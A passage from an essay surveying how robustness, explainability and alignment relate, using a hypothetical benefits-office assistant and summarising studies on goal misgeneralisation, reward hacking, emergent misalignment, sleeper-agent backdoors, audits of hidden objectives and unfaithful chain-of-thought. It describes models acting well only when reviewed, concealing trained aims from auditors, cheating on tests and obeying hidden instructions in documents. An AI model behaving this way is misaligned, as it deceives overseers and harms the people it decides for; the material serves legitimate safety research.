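Robustness is unusual in that it is always the robustness of something else, which Freiesleben and Grote call the target. It can therefore be combined with any of the other properties or their opposites. The cost-cutting assistant, for example, is robustly misaligned. Freiesleben and Grote also say that few things stay stable under every possible change, and that how much variation is acceptable should depend on the use. They would accept less variation in a model that supports clinical decisions than in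 one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

Properties that are otherwise independent can conflict if one of them is defined too strictly. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, considers a strict kind of robustness: whenever a model shows a behaviour on one input, it also shows it on every sufficiently similar input. If small steps can lead from any realistic input to any other, a model that shows the behaviour on one input must also show it on the next, and so on to the last. The model must therefore show the behaviour on every realistic input or on none.

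In the benefits office, an assistant whose decision never changes when a claimant's income rises by one cent must therefore grant every claim or refuse every claim. The cost-cutting assistant passes this test, while an assistant that applies the law fails it, because the law requires the decision to change at an income limit. The conflict disappears if the office requires the decision's acceptability, rather than the decision itself, to stay constant, because the lawful decision changes at the limit but is right on both sides of it. An assistant that makes occasional errors would still fail the strict test, which is a good reason to use a graded measure like A(Q). Hornischer also considers a probabilistic notion of robustness a promising start.

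### Values that require consistency and reasons

So far, we have used v to judge each decision separately, without considering the letter. If the office's values also include treating people equally and giving them reasons, alignment with these values is no longer fully independent of reproducibility and explainability.

Equal treatment is a relation between decisions. If two claimants submit identical files and the inconsistent assistant grants only one of the claims, part of what is wrong is the difference between the two decisions. To represent this, the office would need a function that scores sets of decisions together. The original measure is enough if the law allows only one decision on each claim, because an assistant with an A(P) of 1 then treats identical claims identically. But the law may leave some discretion, for example to award the benefit for either six or twelve months.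 If both awards are acceptable, an assistant could choose between them at random and still score 1, and only the additional value of equal treatment would rule this out.

This requires only limited consistency. The office can vary the wording of its letters without treating anyone unequally, and claimants aren't affected by whether the supplier could train the same model again from scratch.

The office can include reasons by letting y stand for both the decision and the letter. The cost-cutting assistant's score then drops from 0.60 to 0, because even its correct refusals rest on an unlawful reason. Citing the income limit while still deciding on cost would not fix this, because the claimant would get a false reason. Full alignment therefore requires a faithful explanation of each decision, but not of everything the network computes.

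Full alignment with these values requires some consistency and some explanation, but having both doesn't make a system aligned. The cost-cutting assistant has plenty of both and is still misaligned. Partial alignment doesn't guarantee either, because an assistant could get most things right and fail only at giving reasons.

### Narrow and wide alignment

Whether the four properties are independent depends partly on what people mean by alignment. In the narrow sense, a system is aligned if it pursues a given objective. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defended a version of this definition on the podcast AXRP (2021), calling a system "intent aligned" if it is "trying to do what we want it to do". *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* found other authors who focus on coordinating objective functions, the mathematical statements of what a system should optimise. Although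 Ji and colleagues define the field broadly, they also write that alignment is more about a system's objectives than its capabilities.

The narrow sense is useful in practice because it separates trying from succeeding. If the brittle assistant is trying to apply the law but misreads some claims, it needs to read more accurately. The cost-cutting assistant needs a different objective, and more accurate reading would not help the people it refuses. An assistant can also pursue the right objective even when nobody understands how it works, or when random errors make its decisions vary.

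However, what counts as aligned in the narrow sense depends on who supplies the objective. If the treasurer's only objective is to pay out as little as possible, the cost-cutting assistant is perfectly aligned with it. If the office wants claimants to receive reasons, an aligned assistant must try to provide them, though it need not succeed.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* considers the emphasis on objective or reward functions a limitation of alignment research. Gabriel supports this criticism by arguing that the training method may affect which values developers can build in. He therefore doubts the "simple thesis" that they can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like later. Reinforcement learning maximises a numerical reward, which suits moral theories that tell people to maximise some good, such as happiness. It suits rights less well, because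 a right forbids certain treatment of a person even when that treatment would increase the total good. A claimant's right to reasons seems to be such a right. An assistant rewarded for its total number of correct decisions might stop explaining a few difficult refusals if that let it process more claims.

In the wide sense, an aligned system acts in accordance with everything the relevant people value, including how it treats them. Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist conception of alignment, which ties AI to some plausible set of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist one, which seeks the correct or best set for a whole society. He argues that we may eventually need to go beyond the minimalist one, because AI could be safe and reliable yet far from what is best. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) describes "social value alignment", which requires AI to embody principles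 that the people it affects widely endorse. Benefit claimants would probably endorse equal treatment and the right to be given reasons.

Value alignment and explainability may also be connected through how a system works. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) suggests that a system with an internal model of what its actions cause could explain why it expects an action to endanger a particular value. For instance, an assistant that could predict an eviction could cite that risk when it flags a refusal for review. Such a model makes explanation easier but doesn't guarantee it, since a system could predict the eviction and leave it out of the letter.

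In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix treats opacity and distribution shift as sources of misalignment, because they limit what people know about a system. Even a system with a perfectly specified objective can therefore be misaligned if people can't effectively monitor or verify what it produces. He calls objectives, information and the choice of whose interests count "orthogonal", but only in the sense that we can analyse them separately. In practice, problems with any one of them can worsen problems with the others.

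In the economic model behind this account, an agent who shares the principal's interests may still do something the principal doesn't want because one of them lacks information, so it makes sense to study information alongside objectives. But counting a lack of monitoring as misalignment in itself seems to confuse being aligned with being known to be aligned. If an opaque assistant already decided every claim and treated every claimant as the office's values require, better monitoring would not change its decisions. It would give the office a reason to rely on the assistant. Explainability, a separate property from alignment, contributes to trustworthiness by providing that reason.

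## When is a failure of robustness also a failure of alignment?

After the factory closure mentioned earlier, hundreds of people apply for housing benefit with a letter about severance pay instead of a payslip. One benefits assistant misreads the amounts in these letters and contradicts itself from one claim to the next. Another rejects all of these claims, with clear and well-argued explanations. In the old claims it learned from, nearly everyone entitled to the benefit had a payslip, so it learned to look for the payslip instead of comparing income with the legal limit. Both assistants lack robustness, because their decisions get worse when the claims change. The second is also misaligned, because it competently applies a rule that nobody wanted.

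In goal misgeneralisation, a system stays competent under new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, class it as a kind of robustness failure, but they study it because it produces systems with unintended goals, the central concern of alignment research. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, originally called it "objective robustness failure".

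In one experiment, Shah and colleagues made the same agent fail in both ways. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent steered skilfully around the obstacles and followed the bot, even though its input showed its score falling. Its skill at following the bot earned it a large negative score, whereas an agent that does nothing in this game usually earns 0 or 1 point.

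The two failures are harder to tell apart when a system only makes decisions on files. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a model as capable of a task if people can quickly tune it to do the task well, for instance with better instructions or a few examples. The office could tell the assistant in its instructions that a severance letter counts as proof of income. If the decisions then become correct, the assistant could read the letters all along. But the new instruction might also have supplied a fact that the assistant lacked, and a system that lacks a fact isn't necessarily pursuing the wrong goal. The office would have to check whether the assistant's materials already included the rule.

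### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning on 100,000 automatically generated levels, for 200 million time steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end of these levels, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin was at a random reachable place.

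The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. The reward had been correct on every training level, so the goal wasn't badly specified. But "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent learned to go right, which was apparently easier.

To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply to the right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time. They also examined the critic, the part of the trained system that estimates future reward. It gave the highest values to positions beside the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images, its estimates did not differ significantly depending on whether a coin was visible. The critic had therefore learned to value the wall, while the part that chose the actions had learned to go right.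 This suggests that a trained system may not have a single aim.

Counting successes alone would have hidden most of this. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. Armstrong and colleagues think the remaining difference may only reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also report 71.70% for their company's method, which used one piece of human feedback about the goal, but the method is proprietary.

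Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a way to describe why such a small share could matter. Let α be the share of training cases in which the true goal and the proxy call for different behaviour, and β the same share once the system is in use. The danger is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. In the benefits office, suppose the payslip rule gives the right decision whenever it agrees with the law and the wrong one otherwise. An assistant that follows this rule decides 1 − α of the training claims correctly and 1 − β of the later ones. If α is 0.01 and β is 0.90, its score falls from 0.99 to 0.10, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

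Some training data fits more than one goal, so it can't be used to determine which one is right. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding cases where the red line lay in its way, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, which couldn't be inferred from the training. Calling the choice "misgeneralisation" therefore assumes that somebody has stated the intended goal independently of the data. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats predicting an agent's choice between two objects from its training history as a research problem.

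### Language models that choose option A

Early examples in language models were fairly harmless. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. When they prompted it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, its output was "What's 6?" It had learned the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

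Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) reported a closer counterpart to CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions and used reinforcement learning to train small open models on 1,266 of them, with the correct answer always at option A. They trained control models on the same questions with the options shuffled. All the models then took a test of 135 new questions with shuffled options, on which guessing would score about 25%.

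Many models had learned to choose A. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67% after training with shuffled answer positions and chose A 33% of the time. After training with the answer always at A, it scored about 26% and chose A 99% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models were mostly unaffected, but Llama 3.1-8B's score fell to 31%, so size alone doesn't determine which models fail.

The retrained models could often still work out the correct answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached the correct number in its written reasoning but then chose a wrong option, usually A, in 29% of its test answers. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rate was 19% by an automatic check of the numbers and 66% when another language model judged the reasoning. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but both methods found far more such cases than they did in the control models.

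The habit also spread beyond mathematics. Mishra and colleagues gave the models a choice between a harmful option and honest work. The retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option in 84% of 50 attempts when it was option A, and never when it was option B. The test used only one prompt, but it shows that a system can make a harmful choice without any preference for harm. If the harmful option had always been option B, the test would have missed the problem.

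### Emergent misalignment

In these experiments, the failure extended a misleading pattern in the training data. Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects with no obvious connection to the training. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and published their results in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with code containing a security flaw. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for the eradication of humanity. Matched control models did not do this. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

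In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to advice on health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, and the effect was slightly stronger for subtly wrong answers. Training on correct answers had no such effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

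Later experiments found that the effect varies widely. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein, who found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly among the largest. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six models on data that was half harmful advice and half ordinary chat. Only one showed significant emergent misalignment, in 18% of its answers.

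The most careful comparison so far is *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They left out test items on the same subject as the fine-tuning, because a model trained on bad medical advice will give bad medical advice. For 12 of the datasets they also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers, and the controls hardly changed.

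If r is the rate of a bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, Domingues and colleagues measure the change as

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A rise from 0.20 to 0.60 gives 0.5, because 0.60 is halfway between 0.20 and the worst possible value, 1. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Δ, all behaviours | Δ, deception | Capability (percentage points) | Refusals (percentage points) |
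|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

The capability column helps show whether these models became misaligned or just less capable. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B behaved considerably worse while their scores on knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following rose slightly, so incompetence is a poor explanation. Lost competence may explain part of the change in Ministral-3-14B. The result for Qwen3.8-27B is hard to interpret because the fine-tuning method could alter less of its unusual architecture. That model may therefore not be safer than the others.

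The deception figures look alarming but need careful reading, because the models already scored between 0.46 and 0.70 on deception before fine-tuning. If Gemma-4-31B started at 0.60, for example, a Δ of 0.425 would mean a rise to 0.77. Still, most studies would have missed changes like these, because they report a single rate based on a few questions. On the eight questions that many studies take from Betley and colleagues, the models fine-tuned on insecure code showed no misalignment, although discrimination had increased by 0.18.

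Models can also become misaligned by learning to cheat. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to exploit flaws in their coding exercises went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an attempt at the UK's AI Security Institute to reproduce this with open models. The models reliably learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. One version of Olmo-7B reached an overall misalignment rate of 12.8%, and 65% on a test called "Frame Colleague", but a comparison model that had no opportunity to cheat also became somewhat more misaligned. In one set-up, GPT-OSS-120B became significantly less misaligned. The effect seems real in some models, but it isn't a general consequence of learning to cheat.

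### What explains it

Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning, rewarding wrong answers and punishing right ones, and it became misaligned. A reward is only a number, so it carries far less information than a text. The result therefore suggests that a model can become misaligned without copying another model's writing. Copying was a natural explanation for the early experiments, because the wrong answers came from a language model instructed to be wrong, and detailed text might carry over more of that model's character than the errors themselves.

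Wang and colleagues think the training strengthens something the model learned in pretraining. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that breaks the activity down into 2.1 million features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was especially important. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed the misalignment. Some of the retrained reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their chain of thought.

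This is good evidence because it involves intervening on the feature, not only observing it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single features, and could also return misaligned models almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared separately fine-tuned models and found that three of the five most important attention heads (small components of the network) were in the same places every time. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict from a model's internal activity before fine-tuning which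 test questions would later get the more misaligned answers. These results suggest that the fine-tuning draws on something already present in the model.

Other researchers emphasise the intentions that the training data imply, or features of the training process. Domingues and colleagues point out that nobody can yet decide between the theories, because researchers have tested each with different models and data. The theories may also be compatible, since answers that imply bad intentions could be what strengthens the persona.

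Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid improvement largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They reproduced emergent misalignment itself, so their criticism is mainly about how far the measurements can be trusted. They tested only one model, mostly on one subject, but their results are a reason to distrust any study that doesn't control for the length and style of its training answers.

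### Misaligned or merely insecure?

Suppose a claimant talks the assistant into approving a claim it should refuse, or a user talks a chatbot into giving harmful advice. Some people would call the model misaligned, and others would say it is only insecure.

The argument for calling the model "insecure" is that the bad aim came from the attacker. The model behaves well with everyone else, and a determined attacker can misuse almost any tool. On this view, developers should protect the model as they protect other software, by screening inputs and outputs, limiting what the system may do without approval, watching for suspicious use and repairing weaknesses as people find them. The office, for example, could require an official to confirm any unusual grant. None of these measures requires changing what the model has learned to pursue, and developers can judge them by how often attacks succeed.

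It can be argued that a model that refuses only until somebody finds the right wording is misaligned, because it doesn't behave as its developers intended. This is the same argument given earlier for a broad definition of alignment. The model may have learned to refuse certain kinds of request without learning what is wrong with them. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that alignment training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. If the model is misaligned, the remedy would be better training, so that it keeps to the same values under unfamiliar wording. Filters would still be useful, but they wouldn't correct the fault in the model.

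Experiments suggest that a willingness to help with harmful requests is different from a general tendency towards harm. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, without refusal training. Its misalignment score was 7%, which came from a few narrow areas such as its answers to vulnerable users, and it showed no general tendency towards harm. After fine-tuning on wrong advice, it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version did after the same fine-tuning. Refusal training therefore didn't prevent fine-tuning from causing misalignment, and the model behaved well on most ordinary questions without it.

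The reverse also occurs, though less clearly. Rao and colleagues found that their misaligned model gave harmful answers to innocent questions, while its answers to harmful requests stayed largely the same. Domingues and colleagues found that refusal rates changed by less than seven percentage points, even in the worst model. However, that model produced much more dangerous content (Δ = 0.643), so the two problems can appear together.

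The distinction matters in practice because emergent misalignment involves no attacker. A filter for suspicious requests would let through a question about making money quickly, and the model's answer would be harmful. Developers who treat such a model as insecure will protect it from users who are doing nothing wrong.

One way to tell whether an attack exposes a failure of alignment is to ask what the attack changed. If a claimant's forged payslip gives the assistant a false belief about her income, the assistant may still be applying the law as the office intended, but it needs a way to verify documents. If she hides an instruction in the tenancy agreement and the assistant obeys, it has treated her as though she had the office's authority. That is at least partly a failure of alignment, because the office doesn't want claimants to decide their own claims. The clearest case is a model that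 recognises a request as harmful, has no false beliefs about it and helps anyway. Even if it is aligned with the user at that moment, it isn't aligned with the developers' values.

A successful attack does not by itself show that a model is misaligned. Attackers found tens of thousands of exploits in the 2025 competition mentioned earlier, so if one successful attack were enough, probably every chat system would count as misaligned. The word would then no longer distinguish a model that produces harmful output only after days of effort from one that does so unprompted. But treating every successful attack as a security problem is also a mistake, because it assumes that the model had the right values and the attacker got around them. Evaluators need to check that assumption by testing the model when nobody is attacking it.

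### When the unwanted behaviour is robust

The examples so far involved good behaviour that failed to last, but training can also fail to remove bad behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, deliberately trained models to behave badly when a particular cue appeared and well otherwise, and found that the bad behaviour could survive ordinary safety training. Because the researchers induced the behaviour, the experiment doesn't show that it arises by itself, only that standard training may fail to remove it once it is there.

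Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, give a simple account of how this could happen. They treat a model as a mixture of several policies, where a policy is a way of responding to any input:

π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + … + w_Nπ_N(y | x).

Here x is the input, y is the response, and each weight w is the probability that the model follows that policy. Suppose that reinforcement learning changes only the weights. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy that earns less than the highest reward on the training tasks then shrinks towards zero. Policies that tie for the highest reward all keep some weight, and those that started with more gain weight relative to the others. A policy's behaviour outside the training tasks does not affect how its weight changes.

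This explains why reviewing more of the same files may not help the benefits office. One policy applies the law, and another applies it only in files that officials are likely to read. Both earn full reward on reviewed files, so training on those files can't favour the honest policy. If the other policy started with more weight, training would even strengthen it.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a small model with two policies, called Alice and Bob. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. The questions differed only in their labels. After reinforcement learning on label A alone, accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63 and accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero, although the model had not lost the ability to answer. In another experiment, the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 fixed the model's poor performance for that year but not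 for 2026 or 2027, and then training on 2026 did not improve performance for 2027. A developer who retrained such a model every year would see it improve each time but face the same failure the next year.

These models also had behaviour built in on purpose, but there are signs of something similar in less artificial cases. Mishra and colleagues trained the models that always chose A for another 200 steps with shuffled options. Some recovered on mathematics, but two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time on questions about other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on three countermeasures that developers use in production against emergent misalignment. All three reduced it, but some of the remaining misalignment appeared only in particular contexts, including harmless ones.

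Wang and colleagues, however, fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with only 200 good examples. Emergent misalignment therefore seems easier to remove than behaviour deliberately trained to depend on a cue, although a test without the right cue can't show whether the misalignment is gone or only hidden.

Robustness is valuable only if the system's aims are good. Making an assistant more resistant to retraining, unusual inputs and pressure from users protects its aims whether they are good or bad, so a bad aim becomes harder to correct. Developers therefore have a reason to check what a system is pursuing before they make it harder to change. This is difficult in practice, because goal misgeneralisation often shows up only under the new conditions that robustness tests create.

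A full definition of alignment already covers robustness. By the measure of robust alignment given earlier, a system that fails in some relevant condition was never fully aligned, so robustness adds nothing to the definition.

But the definition doesn't help anyone repair a system. The assistant that misreads severance letters and the one that insists on payslips get the same score if they wrongly refuse the same people, but the first needs training on unfamiliar documents and the second needs training cases that separate having a payslip from having a low income.

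## Can explanations show what a system values?

To choose the right repair, the office has to find out why its assistant refuses these claims. It could check which details in the file affected the decision, examine what happens inside the network, or read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. All three provide evidence about the assistant's aim, but even an accurate explanation of any of these kinds can leave that aim unclear.

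### Which details mattered

Feature attribution methods score each feature of an input by how much it affected the output. One of the best known is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. As Cresswell describes it, LIME builds a sparse linear model, a weighted sum of a few features, that behaves like the complex model being explained near one input. The weights show how much each feature matters near that input.

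Suppose an official wants to know why the assistant refused a claim. LIME makes many altered copies of the file, for example with a payslip added or the income changed, and records the assistant's score f(z) for each copy z. A score of 1 means a certain grant and 0 a certain refusal. LIME then fits

g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + … + w_kz_k

by choosing b and the weights w so that the sum of π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies is as small as possible. Each of z₁ to z_k is 1 if the copy has a certain detail and 0 if it doesn't, and π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original file. LIME also keeps the number of non-zero weights small so that people can read the result.

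LIME can expose a rule that nobody wanted, such as the assistant's insistence on payslips. Let P be 1 if the file contains a payslip, and L be 1 if the income is below the legal limit. If the assistant scores every file with a payslip at 0.9 and every other file at 0.1, LIME finds g = 0.1 + 0.8P + 0L. The official can see that the payslip decided the case and the income made no difference. But the weights don't show why the assistant follows this rule. They could be the same whether it mistakes payslips for proof of entitlement or refuses claims without them to save money.

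LIME can also give an accurate explanation that doesn't show the system's aim. Suppose an assistant applies the income limit only in files marked for review and refuses all the others. If R is 1 for a marked file and 0 otherwise, the assistant's score is f = L × R. An official who runs LIME on a marked file and lets it alter everything except the mark gets g = L, which fits perfectly and shows only the lawful ground for the decision. If LIME also alters the mark, and all four combinations of L and R count equally, the best fit is g = −0.25 + 0.5L + 0.5R. The weight on R is a warning sign, but it appears only if somebody thought to include the mark. Even then, the formula is wrong by 0.25 for every combination, because a weighted sum can't express "apply the law only if somebody will check".

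Cresswell cites research which found that attribution methods often describe a model's behaviour less accurately for some groups of people than for others. They may also fail to show that a model relies on a sensitive attribute, which would hide active discrimination. A weight of zero on the postcode therefore doesn't prove that the assistant doesn't use it.

### Looking inside the network

Two assistants that behave identically in every test may still work differently inside, so studying a network's internals could in principle reveal an aim that its behaviour doesn't. To test this, researchers need a model whose aim they already know. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward, and then trained it not to disclose this. Four teams that didn't know the objective audited the model, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart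 and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Auditors can therefore sometimes uncover an aim that a model has learned to conceal. In a similar auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues, however, access to inputs and outputs alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

A team that has learned the answer can't audit the same model again, which makes it hard to compare methods. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to audit. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Some models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. All the models then received further training not to disclose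 it. Haiku investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

With an ordinary chat interface, Haiku succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The most useful tools used a second model to write many varied prompts, and didn't involve the network's internals. Some prompts, for example, made the audited model continue a piece of raw text or write the user's next message. The best of these tools raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the network's internal activity raised average success on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models whose training had explicitly penalised disclosure, the same tools made Haiku slightly less successful than with chat alone.

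In one case, studying a model's internals helped uncover a bias. Some models were biased against AI regulation, but only when they discussed specific laws. Using chat, Haiku discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts on one such model. It succeeded in 8 of 16 after a tool of the kind that revealed the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o found features related to AI governance and criticism of government. The features indicated only the topic, which a model that supports regulation would also need to represent, so Haiku had to question the model about particular policies to find out which side it took. Two of the tools that generated prompts did better on this model, with 15 successes in 16 attempts.

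In other cases, the internal evidence was there but Haiku couldn't interpret it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results directly into its code. The tool found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but Haiku kept asking general questions about coding. Another tool adjusted the models' internal activity to make them more honest, but they often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and Haiku's success rate fell to 22.3%.

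These models may be easier to audit than real ones, because narrow fine-tuning leaves fairly readable traces in a network. A more capable investigator might also make better use of the tools. Even so, the results show that an unsuccessful search can prove little. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. Suppose the office thinks there is a 50% chance that its assistant has a hidden aim, and its audit has that success rate and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to 44%. The best tool on an easier group succeeded in 86.6% of investigations, and at that rate the chance would fall to 12%, but nobody knows which group a real assistant resembles.

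*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a newer method, the "Jacobian lens", which identifies representations that a model is ready to put into words. It can do this at any point in the model's processing, even if the model never writes them down. According to Anthropic, whose model Claude was tested, these representations affect the model's performance and can serve many purposes. For instance, once "France" is active, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked these representations, Claude still held normal conversations but lost its more advanced abilities.

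This could help an auditor if the assistant silently works out what the reviewing officials want to see. It would probably help less if the assistant refuses claims without payslips out of habit, because most of what a language model does, such as using correct grammar or recalling simple facts, doesn't involve these representations. The evidence is also new. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which checks the technique but doesn't test whether the lens can find a hidden aim.

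### The reasoning that a model writes

A chain of thought is easier to read than internal activity, and it sometimes settles what a model was doing. The agent mentioned earlier had clearly not misunderstood its task, because it described its own exploit as out of scope and then continued. But the absence of such a remark is weak evidence about what a model was doing, because a model can leave out what influenced it.

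Researchers usually measure such omissions with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint influenced it, and they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues ran this test at Anthropic in 2025. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. However, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes 25% as the rate for some kinds of hint.

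Young extended the test to 12 open models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then classified whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. A second method searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Model | Acknowledged the hint, Sonnet's judgement (%) | Acknowledged the hint, keywords and panel (%) | Difference (percentage points) |
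|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 | +7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 94.7 | +9.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 71.9 | −9.1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3 | 96.0 | +20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 | +20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1 | 91.2 | +18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 | +30.6 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8 | 75.1 | +12.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9 | 67.4 | +6.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9 | 80.2 | +23.3 |
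| QwQ-32B | 56.3 | 66.5 | +10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 | −2.6 |

The overall rate was 69.7% when Sonnet judged, much higher than in the earlier study, but the two studies are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the earlier study and 74.8% in this one. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more as an acknowledgement, and that the model itself may have changed. The ranking also depends on the judging method, since Qwen3.5-27B came seventh when Sonnet judged and first by the other method. The percentages therefore depend on the test as well as the model. Model size explained almost none of the variation.

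Models acknowledged a hint 79.4% of the time when it claimed to come from an illicitly obtained answer key, 53.9% when it claimed to be a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it claimed to be their own earlier answer. The professor's opinion is the most relevant case for the benefits office, because an assistant that decides whatever the reviewing officials will approve is also deferring to people. The office worries most about an assistant that aims for approval, and the assistant's reasoning may be least informative about that aim.

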